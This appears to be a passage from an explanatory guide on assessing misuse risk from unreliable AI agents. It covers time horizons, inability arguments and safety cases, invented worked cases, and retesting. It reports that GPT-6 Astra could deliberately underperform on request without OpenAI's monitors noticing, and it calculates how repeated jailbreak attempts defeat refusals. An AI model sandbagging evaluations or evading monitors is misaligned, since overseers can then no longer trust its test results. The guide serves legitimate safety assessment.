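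The starting point is uncertain too. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who works at METR, predicted in January 2026 that the best 50% horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the January forecasts much too conservative. The 95% confidence interval for METR's estimate runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. At one doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers 13 months of progress, more than the whole 11-month estimate. The November update added much longer tasks, which should help with measuring newer models.

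Length may not be the only obstacle, since models also did less well on the update's tasks that call for judgment. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers train models with reinforcement learning, in which a model practises a task and training strengthens whatever succeeded. This works well when a program can check the result at once, as in coding and mathematics, but badly when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm. Epoch AI found that recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that it might not extend to work that is harder to verify.

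An assessor can therefore ask whether a developer could build an automatic test for each missing ability. Breaking into a computer system is easy to test, since the intruder either gains control or doesn't, so a deficit there is likely to be short-lived. Choosing a promising line of research, or judging which of several plans will still look sensible in six months, gives much slower feedback, and a deficit there may last longer. This is only a tendency, because skills that models learn from coding may carry over to other work.

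### Whether real work lags behind the benchmarks

Some critics think that estimates like these far exceed what agents can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared METR-based estimates with data OpenAI and Google had published on their agents' internal work. The estimates were made by converting scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results, into time horizons. At an 80% success rate, the estimated horizons were 33 times as long as the horizon for OpenAI's internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied. The proposed explanation is that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark, while real work is messy.

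Epoch AI's tests of models on its own work support part of this. The group gave leading models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong, Burnham and Bye still count this as failure, because Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. The models did better on well-defined tasks than on open-ended ones. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again no model met the employee standard (Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*).

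The lag is real, but it protects people from misuse less than these figures suggest. An 80% horizon is a sensible measure for an employer, who wants acceptable work nearly every time, but a misuser may need only one success. Naam's figures imply an 80% horizon of about 12 minutes for OpenAI's internal work. With a constant hazard rate, such an agent would complete only about 3.5% of three-hour tasks. Yet *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), the source of Naam's OpenAI data, estimates unaided success at 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The agents evidently fail some short tasks for reasons other than length, which lowers the 80% horizon even though they can complete many long tasks. Impossible tasks, one of the criticisms Naam answers, also lower it. If more than one task in five is impossible, no agent can reach 80%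 at any length.

A lag also shrinks if agents get better at real work. The Remote Labor Index measures how often agents complete paid freelance projects, from architecture to video editing, to a standard a client would accept. The best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out. Fable 5 has since reached 15.8%, partly with better supporting software, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. If real-work horizons doubled as fast as METR's, a 33-fold gap would mean a delay of about 18 months. Naam's evidence suggests they grow more slowly, which would make the delay longer, but it covers only a few months at one company.

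The objection is strongest when the harm depends on open-ended work that wary people will judge, such as a long fraud against a careful victim, though a misuser could still take work that meets 65% of the requirements and fix the rest by hand. It is weakest for network attacks, where success is easy to check and the Astra models have already beaten a cyber range with no planted attack route.

Even in messy work, AI agents overcome deficits one task at a time. Epoch AI dropped basic chart-making from its tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and the group now partly automates that job. The average score on the remaining tasks did not reflect this improvement, so an assessor who relies on a deficit in agents' judgment should keep testing the specific task the harm depends on.

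## Putting the steps together in one judgement

An assessor who concludes that a model can't cause a particular harm is making an inability argument. Developers use such arguments in safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers keep a safety case up to date from the start of development until the system is retired. A conclusion about an AI agent also needs to be kept up to date, because one new model can make it wrong.

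### How an inability argument works

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works out an early version for cyberattacks. It defines inability as the model being unable to do the harm "even absent any safeguards", so refusals and account bans don't count as inability.

The developer first picks the easiest ways to do serious harm, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a technically minded non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer then chooses proxy tasks, test problems that stand in for the real attack. Finally, it measures how well the attacker does on these tasks with the model's help. If the non-expert still performs below the level of a cybersecurity apprentice, the developer concludes that the model doesn't make this attacker dangerous.

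Goemans and colleagues list ways the argument could fail, which they call defeaters. For example, evaluators under commercial pressure might choose tasks the model does badly. They also note that they treat each claim as either true or false, and suggest giving each a probability instead. If an argument needed ten independent claims and the developer was 95% sure of each, it could be only about 60% sure of the conclusion.

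The template has two other weaknesses that matter for unreliable agents. It measures how much skill a model adds, but a misuser may gain more from extra attempts than from extra skill. Goemans and colleagues name this as a subject for further work. The template also assumes that a model that fails at the easiest attacks will fail at harder ones, but in Irregular's tests GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on challenges labelled Hard than on those labelled Easy.

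A newer problem is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in a test. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues thought the models of the time were very unlikely to be capable of it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that by September 2026, when researchers told GPT-6 Astra to underperform, it could do so without OpenAI's monitors noticing. That doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted, but low scores are now weaker evidence that a model lacks an ability.

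### How developers use the argument now

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro was an inability argument. OpenAI makes similar arguments under its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks with two capability levels. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development.

A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human intervention, it can find unknown flaws in many hardened, critical systems and build working exploits of every severity. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, given only a high-level goal.

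OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, which was still in development. It tightened security and paused work that didn't meet the new requirements. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that the model met the Critical threshold. OpenAI therefore acted as soon as it could no longer argue that Astra fell below the threshold, without waiting for proof that the model had reached it.

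A model that needs an expert's help with one step could fail the first condition because of the words "without human intervention", yet a group that includes such an expert could still do the harm. OpenAI's own tests also ruled out such help. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), experts supervised the model as it attacked a browser and an operating system but were not allowed to give it ideas, although in most research of this kind a person directs the agent. Astra succeeded anyway, but a failure would have shown little about what a skilled group could do with it.

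Once the inability argument fails, safety depends on safeguards, which repeated attempts can also defeat. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to bypass a model's refusals. If the other 8.5% succeeded and the prompts worked independently, a misuser who tried 20 would have an 83% chance of bypassing the refusals at least once. Monitoring and account bans add protection. In another test, OpenAI counts the model as safe at a given number of attempts only if it resists all of them, which is pass^k applied to refusals.

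OpenAI still relies on something like an inability argument in biology, where it is only beginning to prepare for models that reach the Critical level. Astra scored below the threshold on all four current tests for that level, three of which are new. On one of the new tests, predicting how mutations change a protein's function, it scored 0.40 against a threshold of 0.60. OpenAI set the thresholds for the new tests partly by surveying 14 outside experts and expects to revise them, so the argument depends heavily on expert judgement.

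OpenAI is also extending safety cases to training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) calls for structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, and describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". 卜's Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, adds that someone from another team must write a dissenting report and that any senior reviewer can veto the run.

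In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) doubts that such reviews will stop dangerous models. Westover argues that nobody yet knows how to make a compelling case that a model capable of serious harm is safe, so approval will depend on unprincipled judgements made under pressure to continue. This objection is weaker against inability arguments, which claim that the model isn't capable of the harm, but developers can make fewer of those arguments as models improve.

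### Three worked cases

The three cases below and their figures are invented for illustration. As before, p is the chance that one attempt succeeds, and d is the chance that a failure is terminal.

| | Weakly defended networks | One monitored company | A physical project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 2 successes in 40 runs | 3 successes in 30 runs | 0 successes in 60 trials |
| p | 5% | 10% | 1.6% |
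| Attempts the group can afford | 200 | 100 | 4 |
| d | 0% | 60% | 20% |
| What a person could repair | Slips that any operator can spot | Noisy mistakes that an expert can spot | The missing step, but only with a rare skill |
| Chance of success without an expert | Over 99.9% | 16% | 5% |
| Chance of success with an expert | Over 99.9% | 45% | 73% |
| Verdict | No protection | Some protection, much of it lost if an expert helps | A real margin while the group lacks the skill |
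| Confidence | High | Low | Moderate |

**Weakly defended networks.** A criminal group wants to lock the files of any small company and demand payment. It has bought access to 200 networks that nobody monitors, and it runs a downloadable model, so no provider can close its account. Each attempt costs $50. The assessor tested the agent once on each of 40 similar networks. One run per network is enough because the group will take any victim, so only the average success rate across networks matters.

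At a 5% success rate, the group can expect ten successes for its $10,000. If an operator spends ten minutes checking each attempt and this raises the rate to 20%, the group can expect 40 successes with about 33 hours of work. Because the test was small, the true rate could be as low as 0.6%, but even then the group would have a 70% chance of at least one success, so the assessor can be confident that the agent's failures do not protect anyone.

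That confidence depends on d being zero. If the group instead used a provider's model, and one failure in ten led the provider to shut down the whole campaign, the chance of at least one success would fall to about 34%. An assessor should check whether d is zero before running more tests.

A group wants the design files of a particular company. The assessor tests the agent on a copy of the company's network with a security team on duty, and resets the network only after the agent succeeds or the team shuts it out. The agent succeeds in 3 of 30 runs, and the team shuts it out in 16 of the 27 failures.

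The group has money for 100 attempts but would make only 1.6 on average before it succeeded or lost access for good, so cheaper attempts would not help. An expert who reviewed the agent's plans before each risky step might raise p to 25% and lower d to 40%, which would increase the chance of success from 16% to 45%.

Given the size of the test, p could be anywhere from 2% to 27% and d from 39% to 78%. Combining the extremes puts the chance of success without an expert between 3% and 48%. If ten such groups tried independently, the chance that at least one would succeed is about 82%, though it would be lower if the company learned from earlier attempts. The assessor can report that the agent's failures help protect this company, but not that they keep it safe.

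Suppose a small group wants to build a harmful device. One step requires a manual skill that takes years to learn, and neither the group nor the agent has it. The assessor recruits 60 volunteers with backgrounds similar to the group's, and each tries a harmless version of the step with the agent's guidance, but none succeeds.

If every success rate was equally likely before the trial, the next attempt has about a 1.6% chance of success. The group has materials for four attempts, and one failure in five would injure someone or bring the police, ending its attempts. The group's chance of ever succeeding is therefore about 5%. At the highest success rate compatible with 60 failures, it would be 14%.

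The group might also recruit someone with the skill. If that would raise p to 40%, and the assessor puts the chance of recruitment at 5%, the overall chance of success is about 8%, and nearly half of it comes from the possible recruit. Testing more volunteers would make the assessor more confident that the group can't manage alone, but it wouldn't help estimate the chance of recruitment.

The deficit provides a real margin, but 8% may still be far too high if the device could kill thousands of people. Goemans and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a separate decision, which must also weigh a system's benefits. The assessor's job is to estimate the 8% and explain what it depends on.

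### What to record

A verdict is useful only if readers can tell when it stops applying. For the monitored company, the record might look like this.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Model and tools | Exact version, supporting software and settings; refusals switched off |
| Number of runs | 30 runs, 3 successes; 16 of 27 failures were terminal |
| Budget | 50 million tokens a run; results stopped improving at 30 million |
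| Human help allowed | None in the main test; an expert reviewed each risky step in a second test |
| Defences present | A security team of three, on duty throughout and expecting an attack |
| End of validity | Six months after the test, or sooner if a new model is better at evading detection or the company changes its monitoring |

In OpenAI's tests, the model Astra first broke into the browser after 29 hours, but experts then found that the version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. A record that gave only the browser's name would not have shown that the two versions differed.

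Refusals can also distort a score. On a test of troubleshooting laboratory procedures, Astra scored 48%, or 63% after OpenAI adjusted for refusals. An assessor who wants to know what the model can do needs the adjusted figure.

### When to test again

An assessor can retest at fixed intervals or whenever something changes, such as the model, its tools or its price.

Tests at fixed intervals are easy to plan, which helps when they need a security team or dozens of volunteers. A developer can't avoid them by calling a new model a minor update. They also catch unannounced changes, such as a company letting its monitoring lapse.

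But AI capabilities can rise sharply between tests. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that GPT-5 scored 27% on a set of security challenges in August 2025 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Testing every six months could have missed the whole rise. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, they will grow tenfold in a year.

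Retesting after every change avoids this delay, but it is expensive, and someone has to notice the change. That can be hard when an outside developer improves the supporting software, which may raise a model's success rate without a new release. The assessor can limit the retesting by identifying which figure the verdict depends on. For the monitored company, a price cut hardly affects the verdict, because detection ends the attempts long before the money runs out, but a model that is better at evading detection could overturn it within a day. For the physical project, the main reasons to retest are a model that teaches manual skills better and any sign that the group has found an expert.

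It is probably best to retest after any change that could affect the verdict, and by a fixed date regardless. Developers' policies already partly combine the two. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that developers typically commit to evaluating models during training, before deployment and afterwards. OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, called for new tests at least every time effective training compute doubled, according to a forum post, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* supported testing this often because one important ability, learning from examples in the prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute.

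A rule based on training compute misses improvements that come from better tools or longer attempts. By December 2025, OpenAI was planning and evaluating as if each new model could reach the High level in cybersecurity. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements in California and the EU, adds further triggers. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that updates are due when a model's capabilities change materially or new integrations raise the risk, and that OpenAI reviews the framework at least once a year. That review covers the policy and doesn't guarantee a new test of every model. A price cut alone would change neither capabilities nor integrations, but it could let a misuser make many more attempts.

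These rules may soon change. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework to cover training as well as deployment. It also reports that the September guidelines for training include a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the safety case. An assessor outside a developer can borrow that idea by stating in advance which discovery would invalidate the verdict.

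### Common errors and how to spot them

| Error | Sign in a published assessment |
|---|---|
| Treating an average as the success rate on every task | No results for individual tasks |
| Ignoring retries | One success rate, with no number of attempts or cost per success |
| Treating a few failures as proof of inability | "Cannot" or "unable", without the number of runs or an upper limit |
| Testing with too little budget or poor tools | One token limit, or many runs that end at the limit |
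| Counting refusals as inability | No mention of whether safeguards were on |
| Ignoring human help | A conclusion about misuse based only on "autonomous" runs |
| Applying results from an undefended network to a defended one | No account of who could notice or respond |
| Assuming that one missing ability blocks every route | Only one pathway to the harm |
| Subtracting prevented attacks from accidents | A single net figure for safety |
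| Mistaking memory for ability | Test problems whose solutions were public before the model's training ended |
| Letting a verdict outlive its evidence | A claim about "current AI", with no model version or end date |

A surprisingly low score can also be a sign of a faulty test. In one test that OpenAI has since retired, models had to say which of five designed proteins would bind to a target. Astra scored 0% and the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%, although picking one protein at random would have scored about 20%. Each set contained exactly one correct answer, but the models weren't told this and may have chosen several proteins or none. Astra's score therefore probably doesn't prove that it was unable to do the task.

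Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI suspected that it had seen some of the flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, then recalled a different one and used that. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended, and Astra still did much better than Sol.
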